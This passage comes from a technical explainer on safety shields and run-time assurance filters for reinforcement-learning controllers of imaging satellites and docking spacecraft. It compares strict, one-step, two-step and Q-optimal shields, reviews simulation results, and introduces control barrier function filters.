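Alshiekh and colleagues' original shield permits no risk. They treat the problem as a game in which the satellite, or whatever the policy controls, takes an action and the environment then responds in the worst possible way. An action is safe only if the satellite can still avoid every unsafe state afterwards, whatever the environment does.

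Computing a list of safe actions requires planning ahead. In one example, water can flow into a 100-litre tank at up to two litres a second, and the valve must stay open for three seconds once it opens. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres the tank is not yet full, but six more litres could flow in and fill it before the valve can close.

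To find the safe states, the algorithm starts with every state that obeys the rule. It removes any state in which every action could lead outside this set. Each removal can leave other states without a safe action, so the algorithm repeats the check until there are none left to remove. The remaining states are called the winning region, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the satellite inside it.

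In the battery example, the algorithm removes Low first, because either mode could empty the battery there. Medium stays because charging there always leads to High. The strict shield therefore permits both modes at High, only charging at Medium, and neither mode at Low. A satellite that starts at High can alternate between imaging and charging forever without reaching Low.

This result depends on charging being perfectly reliable. Suppose that in one of 10,000 simulations, charging from High or Medium leaves the battery at Low, perhaps because the satellite started with its panels facing away from the Sun. Both modes at Medium can now lead to Low, so the algorithm removes Medium. It then removes High, because imaging there leads to Medium and charging can lead to Low. No states are left, so the shield permits no actions.

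Something similar probably happened to Reed and colleagues, who report that strict shields "never produced a safe action" in their case studies. Their simulations start from random orientations, some of which will be bad for almost any mode. A strict shield doesn't account for how rare a bad outcome is, so running more simulations can only make it stricter, because each run may reveal another way to fail.

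When the list isn't empty and the safety model includes everything that can happen, a strict shield keeps the satellite from ever breaking the rule and never blocks a policy that was already safe. The condition about the model matters because, in Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the game counts the player as having won if the environment does something the model rules out. Alechina and Logan call this choice debatable.

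### Three shields that allow a small risk

Reed and colleagues therefore permit a mode if its risk is below a limit $p$, which they set at 0.05. They define risk in three ways, and each gives a different shield. In the formulas below, $F$ is the set of states that break the rule.

**The one-step shield** looks only at the next state. It permits mode $a$ in state $s$ if

$$\sum_{s' \in F} P(s' \mid s,a) < p$$

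At Medium, imaging has a 2% chance of emptying the battery, so the one-step shield permits it. At Low, the risk is 60% for imaging and 15% for charging, so the shield rejects both and the satellite needs a fallback action. When a satellite has left the safe states, Reed and colleagues choose the mode most likely to bring it back. By the same rule, the satellite should charge at Low, since charging is less risky than imaging.

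According to Reed and colleagues, this shield guarantees safety with probability $1-p$ for only one step. In the example, a picture at Medium followed by the fallback at Low empties the battery with probability $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.15 = 0.167$. If the satellite survives, it is back at Medium and may take another picture. After ten such rounds, which would take an hour with three-minute modes, only about 16% of satellites would still have power, even though the shield would have allowed every picture.

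**The two-step shield** also treats a state as unsafe if it has no permitted mode. It keeps a growing set $U$ of states to avoid, which starts out equal to $F$. The algorithm has three steps:

1. In every state $s$, permit the modes for which $\sum_{s' \in U} P(s' \mid s,a) < p$.
2. Add to $U$ every state that now has no permitted mode.
3. Repeat until $U$ stops growing.

On the first pass, Low has no permitted mode and joins $U$. On the second pass, imaging at Medium leads to either Low or Empty, both now in $U$, so imaging has a risk of $0.98 + 0.02 = 1$ and the shield forbids it. Charging at Medium still leads safely to High. No new state joins $U$ on this pass, so the algorithm stops.

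This is the strict algorithm with some tolerance added. A one-in-10,000 chance that charging leaves the battery at Low would empty the strict shield's list, but it is far below 5%, so this shield's list stays the same. The name "two-step" is a little misleading, because repeating the calculation can rule out states many steps before the danger. If Medium had no permitted mode, for example, the shield would also avoid any other state that nearly always led to Medium. The shield guarantees that, from any state outside $U$, the satellite has a permitted mode, and that every permitted mode keeps it outside $U$ for the next step with probability greater than $1-p$.

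**The Q-optimal shield** calculates how likely the satellite is to break the rule later, assuming that it behaves as safely as possible after the present choice. Let $V_n(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of breaking the rule within $n$ steps from state $s$. It equals 1 for any state in $F$. For every other state, $V_0(s)=0$ and

$$V_n(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{n-1}(s')$$

The algorithm works out $V_1$ for every state, uses it to work out $V_2$, and continues up to the chosen horizon $N$. The shield then permits mode $a$ if

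$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_N(s') < p$$

In the example, the safest behaviour is to always charge. This gives a risk of 0 at High and Medium and 0.15 at Low. Imaging at Medium therefore has a risk of $0.98 \times 0.15 + 0.02 \times 1 = 0.167$, and the Q-optimal shield forbids it. If a state has no permitted mode, the fallback is the mode with the lowest risk.

The horizon can be infinite in Reed and colleagues' definition, but a finite one is often more useful. Könighofer and colleagues point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that an event with a tiny chance at every step will happen eventually, so a probabilistic shield with an infinite horizon can be almost as restrictive as a strict one. They suggest basing the horizon on the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure needs.

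| Battery and mode | Strict | One-step | Two-step | Q-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, imaging | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| High, charging | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Medium, imaging | forbidden | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Medium, charging | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Low, imaging | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
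| Low, charging | forbidden | forbidden, but used as fallback | forbidden, but used as fallback | forbidden, but used as fallback |

The two-step and Q-optimal shields agree here, but either can be stricter. Suppose taking a picture at Medium left the battery at Low 10% of the time and at Medium otherwise. The two-step shield would forbid the picture, because it counts Low as unsafe and 10% is over the limit. The Q-optimal shield would multiply that 10% by the 15% risk of failure at Low and permit the picture, because the result, 1.5%, is under the limit.

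Suppose even the safest mode had a 3% chance of breaking the rule at each step. The two-step shield would permit that mode every time. But over ten steps the risk grows to $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or about 26%, so a Q-optimal shield with a ten-step horizon would permit nothing and leave the satellite on its fallback action.

Reed and colleagues describe the Q-optimal guarantee as the strongest of the three, and its shield is the only one that accounts for how dangerous each later state is. In their simulations, the three shields still behaved similarly, which the researchers take as a sign that the probabilities in their safety model are too cautious.

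### How small risks add up

A limit of 5% sounds fairly safe until a satellite has made many choices. Each run in which Reed and colleagues tested their shields consists of 90 choices, which take four and a half hours. If each choice has a 95% chance of keeping the satellite safe, the chance that all 90 do is

$$0.95^{90} \approx 0.01$$

The two-step guarantee by itself therefore ensures only that a satellite has at least a 1% chance of staying out of $U$ for the whole run. The one-step shield doesn't ensure even that, because the satellite can reach a state such as Low, where the fallback action carries more than 5% risk.

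The Q-optimal shield has the same weakness, even though it looks further ahead. In some state, charging might be perfectly safe, while imaging has a 4.9% chance of immediate failure and otherwise leaves the satellite in the same state. The shield permits imaging because the satellite could charge safely from then on, and it permits imaging again at each later step for the same reason. A policy that takes a picture at every step has about a 1% chance of surviving 90 steps.

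Reed and colleagues say they aim to keep the probability of ever breaking the rule at or below $p$. Their shields apply the same $p$ to each choice separately, which is a much weaker guarantee. But the 1% figure is a worst case, and most permitted modes are presumably far safer. In their simulations, about 1% or fewer of the shielded runs broke the rule, though this result doesn't follow from the guarantee.

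A stricter limit for each step would solve the problem in theory, but it would be hard to verify by simulation. For a 95% chance of making 90 choices without a failure, the risk per choice would have to be about 0.057%. Ten thousand simulations would produce only five or six failures at that rate, too few for a precise estimate. For the same assurance over a year, with 480 choices a day, the risk per choice would have to be about one in 3.4 million, and engineers would need many millions of simulations for each state and mode. The shield would probably become as restrictive as the strict one long before the limit got that low.

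The alternative is to track the risks a satellite has already taken. Könighofer and colleagues discuss a case in which the total risk over four steps must not exceed 10%, and a policy can take one particular risky action only once without exceeding that limit. A shield could always permit the action, permit it only if the policy hasn't used it before, or never permit it. They choose to always permit it, and accept that a policy may then exceed the limit. Permitting it only once would keep the total within the limit, but they note that such methods tend to be cautious and hard to compute, and penalise a policy for past risks that turned out well.

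*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) develops several ways to track how much of its risk allowance a satellite has used. The "optimistic" shield takes the extra risk of each choice compared with the safest available one, multiplies it by the probability that the satellite would reach that point, and adds up the results. Once the total would exceed the allowance, the shield permits only the safest actions.

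In the battery example, suppose the satellite starts at High and its total risk must stay below 0.2. Taking a picture at High adds no risk, and the first picture at Medium adds 0.167, which is within the limit. If the battery survives and returns to Medium, which has a probability of $0.98 \times 0.85 = 0.833$, a second picture there would add $0.833 \times 0.167 = 0.139$ and bring the total to 0.306. The shield therefore blocks the second picture and makes the satellite charge instead, which keeps the total risk at 0.167.

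The account works in this example because the satellite has only one way to continue after each risk. When chance can lead to several situations, the optimistic shield may let a policy use the whole allowance in each of them. Suppose a satellite has an equal chance of reaching situation A or situation B. In each, it can choose between a safe mode and one that certainly breaks the rule, and the total risk must not exceed 50%. A policy that would choose the unsafe mode in only one of the two situations is acceptable, but a policy that would choose it in both always breaks the rule.

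When the satellite arrives in A, the shield has no record of what the policy would have done in B. Blocking the bad mode would interfere with an acceptable policy, but permitting it in both situations would let through the policy that always fails. Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models for which no shield can keep every policy within the limit without interfering with some acceptable policy. A strict shield can avoid this conflict because its limit is zero.

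A shield that guarantees a limit on the whole mission's risk will therefore sometimes block a policy that was safe enough. Heck and colleagues' "pessimistic" shield provides this guarantee by assuming the worst about every situation that didn't occur, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a strict shield. They had better results with shields that start strict and add permissions from logs of past runs, checking after each addition that the total risk is still within the limit. However, such a shield can need a very large log to become permissive.

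*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a safety quantity to the state that the policy uses to choose actions, then restricts which actions the policy can take in each expanded state. If engineers know the probabilities in the safety model, this method guarantees that the total risk stays within its limit both during and after training.

### Removing modes or replacing them

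Once engineers have a list, they can apply it before or after the policy chooses a mode. In what Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding, the policy receives only the permitted modes and picks one. In post-posed shielding, which Reed and colleagues use, the policy picks from all the modes and the shield replaces forbidden choices.

Removing forbidden modes in advance leaves the final decision to the policy, which has been trained to compare the remaining options. A shield that instead replaces a forbidden choice may ignore the policy's next choice. Suppose a policy ranks imaging first, momentum dumping second and charging third, and the shield forbids imaging. A shield that substitutes any safe mode might start charging even though momentum dumping is more urgent. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the policy pass its whole ranking to the shield, which can then take the highest-ranked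 safe mode. For a trained policy that always takes its first choice, this gives the same result as removing the forbidden modes beforehand.

Replacement is easier to add to an existing system because the policy needs no changes and doesn't need to receive the list. An engineer could put a shield behind a policy that someone else trained, or behind a set of hand-written rules. Removing modes requires a policy that accepts a list of forbidden actions as an input. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common training algorithms have versions that support this.

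The difference matters more during training. If the policy chooses imaging and the shield orders charging, the training algorithm has to decide which of the two to credit for the reward. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the mode that the satellite carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss either punishing the policy for the rejected choice or giving that choice the reward that its replacement earned. Under the second option, the policy has no reason to stop choosing dangerous modes, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Even with a punishment, nothing guarantees that the finished policy avoids dangerous modes, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

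Reed and colleagues do not penalise the policy when the shield intervenes, and they found that policies trained this way came to rely on the shield. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub (2026) compared several training methods in *Safety and Performance Considerations in Shielded Autonomous Spacecraft Tasking*, and their results favour replacing unsafe modes and penalising the policy for each intervention.

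Both arrangements still need a fallback action for states where the list of safe actions is empty. The policy then has no mode to choose, so the shield must select the fallback.

### Rules written by hand

A shield can also be written from expert knowledge instead of derived from a safety model. In their earlier study, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub wrote one this way and compared it with Reed and colleagues' three shields. Their shield has two rules. If the satellite is in sunlight and its charge is below a threshold, it must charge. If any wheel is above 70% of its maximum speed, it must dump momentum. If both apply, charging comes first.

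The battery threshold changes with the time until the next eclipse. The shield first estimates how much energy the satellite will use in the dark:

$$P_e = e_d \, P_d$$

Here $e_d$ is the length of the eclipse and $P_d$ the estimated rate of power use. The threshold is then

$$P_t = P_e + P_{min} - t_e \, P_c$$

where $P_{min}$ is a reserve of 0.25, $t_e$ is the time until the eclipse and $P_c$ is the rate at which the panels charge the battery. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub set both rates to 1.0, presumably one full battery per orbit.

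Suppose the next eclipse will last 0.35 of an orbit. Half an orbit before it starts, the threshold is $0.35 + 0.25 - 0.50 = 0.10$, so the satellite may keep taking pictures with a nearly empty battery, because it still has plenty of sunlight ahead. The threshold rises to 0.40 at 0.2 of an orbit before the eclipse, and to 0.60 when the eclipse begins.

An engineer can check these rules in a few minutes, and they require no simulations. But they come without an estimate of the probability of failure, and Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub expect them to fail in cases that the designers didn't consider. One such case might be a satellite using more power than expected during an eclipse, because the battery rule applies only in sunlight. Another might be a wheel that is already above 70%, which could keep speeding up while the battery fills because charging takes priority. In simulation, the hand-written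 shield intervened less often than the computed ones, but slightly more of the satellites using it failed.

In Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's simulation, modes also vary in length. An imaging task can last up to five minutes, and a satellite could become unsafe before it ends, so they designed all four shields to check the satellite every 60 seconds and interrupt the task if necessary. A computed shield's safety model includes the length of a step, so a list based on three-minute simulations doesn't give the risk of staying in the same mode for five minutes.

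The hand-written shield has one clear advantage in that it accounts for the next eclipse. Reed and colleagues' safety model contains only charge, wheel speed and turning rate, so their shield has the same list for a satellite about to enter the Earth's shadow as for one that has just left it. Engineers could add the time until the next eclipse to the safety model. Dividing that time into four brackets would increase the number of states from 100 to 400 and the number of simulations from four million to 16 million.

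## What shields gain and cost in simulated imaging missions

A shield that forbids a picture when the battery is low may save the satellite, or may block a picture that would have done no harm. Engineers can count both outcomes by running the same policy in a simulator with and without a shield. Schaub's research group at the University of Colorado Boulder has done much of this work for imaging satellites. Its shields prevented nearly every satellite loss, but they reduced the number of pictures taken by amounts that varied a good deal, mainly with how the researchers had trained the policy.

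### Five pictures in three orbits

In 2024, Reed and colleagues gave their simulated satellite a harder task than photographing one fixed target. From a randomly chosen low orbit, it had to take at least five sharp pictures of randomly placed targets, alternating between its two imaging modes. Each run lasted 90 choices, or about three orbits, and they tested every combination of policy and shield in 1,000 runs.

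They trained one policy with rewards only for the task. For a second, they also ended the training run and subtracted a point whenever the battery or the wheels went outside their limits. They tested both policies without a shield and with each of their three computed shields, and also trained new policies with a shield in place. The three shields gave nearly the same results, so the table shows only the two-step shield.

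| Reward in training | Shield in training | Shield in the test | Completed the task | Broke a limit | Lost the satellite | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | no | no | 92.7% | 55.3% | 10.9% | – |
| Task and safety rule | no | no | 90.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% | – |
| Task only | no | yes | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0% | about 16 |
| Task and safety rule | no | yes | 86.2% | 0.9% | 0% | about 5 |
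| Task only | yes | yes | 61.6% | 1.0% | 0% | about 49 |
| Task and safety rule | yes | yes | 72.6% | 1.2% | 0% | about 52 |

The last column combines separate averages for runs that completed the task and runs that didn't.

Without a shield, the policy trained only for the task lost about one satellite in nine. The shield prevented all of these losses but reduced the share of completed tasks by almost 11 percentage points. The reduction was less than five points for the policy that had also learned the safety rule, because the shield had to correct only about five choices per run instead of 16.

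The completion column overstates how well the unshielded policies did, because it counts a run as completed even if the satellite broke a limit. Since 55.3% of the task-only policy's runs broke one, at most 44.7% can have completed the task within the limits. With a shield, at least 81.4% did. The benefit is less clear for the policy that had learned the safety rule. Between 79.2% and 88.3% of its runs completed the task within the limits without a shield, and about 86% did with one.

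That result from training alone depended on a detail of the reward that had little to do with safety. Under an existing scheme that gave a reward only after all five pictures, the trained policy lost the satellite in 38.9% of runs. When Reed and colleagues added a small reward for each step towards the goal, losses fell to 1.4%. Both schemes included the same safety rule, and the researchers attributed the difference almost entirely to how rarely the original scheme gave a reward. An engineer who picked the wrong scheme would have had a far more dangerous policy, and a shield protects against that kind of mistake.

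### Why policies come to rely on a shield

The policies trained behind a shield did worst, completing the task in 62% to 75% of runs, depending on the shield and the reward. The shield rejected more than half of their choices.

The lack of a penalty for interventions probably explains most of the problem. Suppose the battery is low and the shield permits only charging. If the policy picks a picture, the shield orders charging instead, and the satellite ends up in the same state with the same reward as if the policy had picked charging. Training therefore can't make the policy prefer charging. When the shield might permit the picture, picking it is the better choice, since a rejected attempt carries no penalty.

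Adding the safety rule to the reward doesn't fix this, because the penalty applies only when the satellite breaks a limit. The finished policies broke one in only about 1% of shielded runs, so training presumably included few violations to learn from. The rule raised the completion rate by about ten points, for reasons the researchers don't explain, but it didn't reduce the number of interventions.

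A policy that leaves the timing of charging and momentum dumping to the shield may end up charging just as a target comes into view, because the shield doesn't take targets into account. A policy that plans ahead can charge when no targets are in view, such as over the ocean.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found the same dependence in simulations that did not involve satellites. Policies trained behind a shield without feedback about unsafe actions failed to learn the safety rule, and when the researchers removed the shield, they broke the rule more often than policies trained without one. When the shield was strict, adding this feedback significantly reduced the violations, even though the shield blocked unsafe actions during training either way.

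Reed and colleagues therefore recommend training without a shield, with the safety rule in the reward, and adding the shield afterwards. This ranking held with all three of their shields. But they seem to have trained only one network per setting, each with just 20 hidden units, so luck in training could account for part of the differences.

### From three orbits to ninety

A company needs its satellites to survive for years, but a training run usually covers a few hours. In 2025, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub followed the advice to train without a shield, using runs of three orbits, and then tested their policies over 90 orbits, or about six days. The satellite had a list of 1,000 to 10,000 requested targets, either spread evenly over the Earth or clustered around large cities. Each successful picture earned the target's priority, a number between 0 and 1. A run ended early if the battery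 reached zero or a wheel exceeded its maximum speed.

The researchers compared three policies. The "normal" policy trained under the test conditions. The "cautious" policy trained with an additional outside torque, which makes the wheels speed up faster and uses more power, so it had to leave more margin. The "greedy" policy trained with a battery so large and a wheel limit so high that it could ignore both, and it learned only to take pictures and send data to the ground. In AVS Lab's *Shielded training with action masking and action replacement*, an example program from Schaub's group, the equivalent setting makes the battery 1,000 times larger and the wheel limit ten times higher.

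The program sets the ordinary battery at 576,000 watt-seconds, which is exactly 160 watt-hours, so the 2025 paper's figure of 160 watt-seconds is almost certainly a unit error.

| Policy | Survived 90 orbits without a shield | With computed shields | With the hand-written shield | Actions corrected by computed shields | Actions corrected by the hand-written shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 49.8% | 99.8–100% | 99.67% | 5.6–6.0% | 1.5–1.6% |
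| Cautious | 76.67% | 100% | 100% | under 3.7% | 0.75% |
| Greedy | 0% | 99.83–100% | 99.5% | 37.5–38.0% | 26.8% |

About half of the satellites that ran the normal policy without a shield failed. If the losses came at a steady rate, about 0.8% of the remaining satellites failed on each orbit, or only 2.3% over the three orbits of a training run. A policy can therefore look quite safe in tests of that length and still lose half a fleet within a week.

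The greedy policy is the most demanding test of a shield because it never deliberately charges the battery or slows the wheels. The battery charges only when the panels happen to face the Sun, which is not enough. In the simulations, every satellite without a shield failed, after an average of 2.38 orbits, or less than four hours. With a shield, at least 99.5% survived all 90 orbits, even though the policy had learned nothing about safety.

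*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) reports an equally large effect from shielding a satellite with the same kinds of action. In 1,000 simulated runs without a shield, every satellite failed well before ten orbits, typically because it ran out of power. With a shield, every satellite stayed safe for all ten orbits. Computing the shield took less than five minutes.

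The percentages published in the 2025 study are consistent with 600 runs for each combination of policy and shield. If that was the number of runs, the hand-written shield lost five satellites in 1,800 runs across the three policies, while the computed shields lost three in 5,400. This suggests that the computed shields are safer, but the comparison is based on only eight losses.

Intervention rates from the 2024 and 2025 studies aren't directly comparable, because three minutes of forced charging counts as one intervention in the 2024 study and can count as three in the 2025 study.

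### The cost in pictures

Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub measured the total reward from each run and the reward per orbit while the satellite was operating. The normal policy earned the most per orbit without a shield, but it earned more in total with any of the four shields because the satellites kept operating longer.

Reward per orbit probably exaggerates how much the shield reduces reward. A target leaves the list once the satellite has photographed it, so fewer remain as the run goes on. If a satellite fails after 20 orbits, its average covers only the period when the list was fullest. AVS Lab mentions this problem in the notes to its program and addresses it by creating 15,000 targets, hiding most of them, and revealing a new one after each successful picture.

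Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub also compared only the runs that lasted all 90 orbits, to remove the effect of early failures. In those runs, satellites using the normal policy without a shield earned about as much reward as shielded satellites. The researchers conclude that shields have little effect on the reward.

That conclusion is probably right for this scenario, but the comparison includes only the half of the unshielded runs that survived. Those satellites may have survived because they started with full batteries and slow wheels. That would give them an advantage over the average shielded satellite, and the comparison would overstate how many pictures the shield loses. It would understate the loss if they survived because the policy happened to charge more often in those runs, since they would have taken fewer pictures as a result. A cleaner test would start a shielded and an unshielded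 satellite from identical conditions and compare their pictures until the unshielded one fails.

The simulated requests also have no deadlines. If the shield delays a picture, the satellite can take it on a later orbit for the same reward, and with only 1,000 requests over six days, it has plenty of time to catch up. The delay would matter more to a customer who needs a picture of a flood by the same evening.

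### Penalising interventions during training

If a policy relies on the shield because interventions carry no penalty, one remedy is to add one. According to the abstract of Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's August 2026 article, policies earned more reward and needed fewer interventions in testing when the shield had replaced their unsafe actions during training, with a penalty for each replacement.

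The 2024 advice to train without a shield came from a study with a different training method, in which shields corrected the policy without affecting its reward. AVS Lab's program uses a sample penalty of 0.1, a tenth of the reward for the most valuable target. With this penalty, picking charging in the low-battery example earns 0, while picking a forbidden picture earns −0.1, although the satellite charges in both cases. Training can therefore teach the policy to pick charging, and the feedback comes immediately instead of an orbit later when the battery runs out.

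Training with penalties may also be better than training without a shield, because a shield intervenes well before the satellite fails. An unshielded policy learns to avoid an empty battery but not to stay within the shield's stricter limits, which may be why the computed shields still corrected nearly 6% of the normal policy's actions in the 2025 study. A policy that loses reward at each intervention can learn those limits and charge beforehand, when there is little to photograph. If the penalty is very large, though, the policy may charge far more than it needs to just to avoid interventions.

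The 2026 result may be less informative about the alternative of removing forbidden actions before the policy chooses, which AVS Lab calls action masking. The network gives each action $a$ a score $l_a$, and the mask $m_a$ is 1 if the shield permits the action and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of choosing the action in state $s$ is then

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{m_a\, e^{l_a}}{\sum_{a'} m_{a'}\, e^{l_{a'}}}$$

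During training, the mask sets a forbidden action's probability to zero, so the policy never tries it and doesn't learn to give it a lower score in that state. The program removes the mask for the test and instead uses a shield that replaces unsafe choices. Its notes indicate that the researchers tested their own policies this way. Without the mask, the policy could pick forbidden actions that it never learned to avoid, and the shield would have to correct them. A satellite that kept its mask in flight wouldn't have this problem.

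Some of the earlier findings held up in the new study by Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub. Shielded policies again performed about as well as the best unshielded ones, with fewer safety violations, and policies trained with safety in mind outperformed those trained without it.

### Learned policies and hand-written rules

A fairer test of a learned policy's value compares it with hand-written rules, with a safeguard behind both. Bajenaru and colleagues made this comparison in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning For Decentralized Control Of Satellites* (2023), with several satellites and up to 1,000 requests. Whitney and Melville (2025) report in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that the learned policy photographed 34.09 targets on average and the rules 33.77. The safeguard intervened 6.85% of the time with the rules and never with the learned policy.

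Taking less than 1% more pictures would hardly justify training and checking a neural network. The absence of interventions is more interesting, because it means the policy stayed within the safeguard's limits while taking at least as many pictures as the rules did. For a policy like that, the safeguard doesn't reduce the number of pictures in normal operation, and it protects the satellite if conditions change.

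The size of the advantage depends heavily on the quality of the rules. Whitney and Melville also cite a study by Zeleke and Kim in which a learned policy scheduled more than 85% of the feasible imaging tasks, while a hand-written method scheduled only 50%. A gap that wide may be due as much to weak rules as to a strong policy.

### When safety is expensive

A shield reduces a satellite's reward most when there are more targets than it can photograph. In the 2025 study, the greedy policy earned more reward than the normal and cautious ones under three of the four shields when there were 1,000 or 2,000 requests. It fell behind when there were more. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub explain that the greedy policy charges its battery only when the shield forces it to, which may happen over a region full of targets. The normal and cautious policies chose better moments to charge and to slow the wheels.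 Every satellite has to spend time on these tasks, so much of the avoidable loss in reward comes from doing them at the wrong time.

Whether missing those pictures is acceptable depends on what would happen without the shield. If the satellite would otherwise be lost, almost any shield is worth using. At a loss rate of 0.8% per orbit, an unshielded satellite lasts about 129 orbits on average, or eight and a half days. A shielded satellite that survived a full year, roughly 5,600 orbits, could miss 97% of its pictures and still take more than the unshielded one.

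Real satellites, however, have a safe mode, which neither the 2024 nor the 2025 simulation includes. More realistically, an unshielded policy would occasionally drive the satellite into safe mode. If each loss in the simulation were a one-day outage instead, the satellite would be out of service about 10% of the time, and a shield would be worthwhile only if it reduced the number of pictures by less than about a tenth.

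The normal and cautious policies would probably meet that condition, since the shields had little effect on their total reward. The 2024 policies that trained behind a shield without penalties might not, because with the safety rule in the reward, they completed about a fifth fewer tasks than the unshielded policy. But it is optimistic to assume that entering safe mode leads only to a one-day outage, since safe mode doesn't always save the satellite. If even a small share of the outages ended in a permanent loss, a company could accept a shield that reduced the number of completed tasks by much more.

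## Correcting thrust and pointing commands

A shield's list of safe actions works for a handful of flight modes, but not for thrust or torque. A spacecraft approaching another has to set its thrust in three directions every second or so, and each setting can be any value up to the thruster's limit.

If the thrusters can push with up to 1 newton in either direction along each axis, rounding every setting to a hundredth of a newton would give 201 settings per axis and about 8.1 million combinations across the three axes. Position and velocity take six numbers to describe, so dividing each number into ten ranges would give a million states. A list with a yes-or-no entry for every pair of state and command would fill about a terabyte, while Reed and colleagues' list of flight modes fits in 50 bytes. Ten ranges would also be far too coarse for docking, where a few centimetres per second matter.

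A safety filter calculates from the equations of motion whether a particular command is safe, so it needs no list. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) is a tutorial on the approach. The controller that proposes the commands can be a learned policy, ordinary control software or a person with a joystick. As with a shield, engineers can replace the controller without verifying the filter again.

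### Safe now and safe later

A spacecraft 50 metres from a target and closing at 1.1 m/s obeys the rule against collisions, because it hasn't touched the target. But if it can brake at no more than 0.01 m/s², it needs $v^2/2a$ = 60.5 metres to stop, so it will hit the target at nearly half a metre per second even if it brakes as hard as it can.

A filter that only checked whether the rule holds now would therefore act too late. The filter has to keep the spacecraft in the safe set, the states from which the available commands can keep the spacecraft obeying the rule forever. A strict shield's winning region is the same kind of set for a system with finitely many states.

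Engineers describe the safe set with a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$, chosen so that $h(x) \geq 0$ inside the set and $h(x) < 0$ outside. For a spacecraft closing on a target, a suitable function is

$$h = 2ad - v^2$$

where $d$ is the distance, $v$ the closing speed and $a$ the strongest braking. When $h$ is zero, the spacecraft needs exactly the remaining distance to stop. At 50 metres and 0.9 m/s, $h = 1 - 0.81 = 0.19$, and full braking would stop the spacecraft with 9.5 metres to spare. At 1.0 m/s, $h = 0$ and nothing is left over.

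The formula is this simple only because the motion is along a line. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the usual methods for finding safe sets don't scale well to complicated systems and often find a set much smaller than the largest possible one. A filter with an unnecessarily small safe set is still safe, but it blocks harmless commands.

### Switching to a backup controller

In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of filter on the same task. The filters differ in how they intervene and how they recognise a safe state.

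A switching filter predicts the state the spacecraft would reach by the next time step under the requested command. If that state is in the safe set, the filter passes the command on. Otherwise it hands control to a backup controller, a simpler control rule designed only for safety. This design is called the Simplex architecture.

The best-known example is the F-16 fighter's ground-collision avoidance system, which predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre. If that path would come too close to the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it rescued a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in 2016. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In tests, they counted an intervention as justified only if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to avoid a crash.

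A switching filter needs a way to recognise safe states. If engineers have a formula such as $h$, the filter only has to evaluate it, which Dunlap and colleagues call the explicit approach. If they have no formula, the filter can use the implicit approach, which simulates the backup controller from the predicted state. The state counts as safe if the simulated spacecraft stays within every limit and ends up in the backup set, a set of states engineers already know to be safe.

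In the docking study, the backup set consists of parking orbits, which are ellipses around the target on which a spacecraft can drift indefinitely without using fuel. These orbits are easy to describe mathematically. The full set of states from which a spacecraft can safely reach one is harder to describe, but the filter can use it without a formula by simulating ahead.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that if the backup controller fails to find a safe path at some step, the spacecraft can keep following the last path that the filter verified. An engineer could therefore even use a neural network to propose recovery paths, as long as the filter checks each one. But the simulation must be accurate, and its errors tend to grow with the length of the path. It also checks only some points along the path, so in principle the spacecraft could briefly break a limit between two of them.

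### Making the smallest safe correction

Switching is abrupt. A controller that asks for slightly too much thrust may suddenly get full braking. The alternative is to look for the safe command closest to the one requested:

$$u_{act} = \arg\min_u \|u_{des} - u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad BC_i(x,u) \geq 0 \ \text{ for every limit } i$$

Here $u_{des}$ is the requested command and $u_{act}$ is the command the filter sends to the thrusters. The expression $\|u_{des} - u\|^2$ measures how much the filter changes the command, and $u$ must stay within the range the thrusters can deliver. If the requested command meets all the conditions, the smallest possible change is zero, so the command passes unaltered. Hobbs and colleagues call this method active set invariance filtering.

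The condition $BC_i$ is the barrier condition. The motion of the spacecraft has the form $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $f$ covers what happens without thrust and $g$ covers the effect of the command. For each limit, the condition is then

$$BC(x,u) = \nabla h(x) \cdot f(x) + \nabla h(x) \cdot g(x)\,u + \alpha(h(x)) \geq 0$$

The first term is the rate at which drift alone changes the safety margin $h$, and the second is the rate at which the command changes it. Their sum is $dh/dt$. The last term, $\alpha(h)$, limits how fast the margin may shrink. It is zero when $h$ is zero and grows with $h$, so a spacecraft may use up some of its margin when it has plenty, but none at the edge of the safe set. If some command meets this condition at every state in the safe set, $h$ is called a control barrier function.

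In the braking example, let $u$ be the closing acceleration, so that a negative $u$ means braking. The distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed grows at rate $u$, which gives

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -2av - 2vu$$

Let $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, with a gain $\gamma$ of 0.1 per second. The barrier condition becomes $-2av - 2vu + \gamma h \geq 0$, or

$$u \leq \frac{\gamma h}{2v} - a$$

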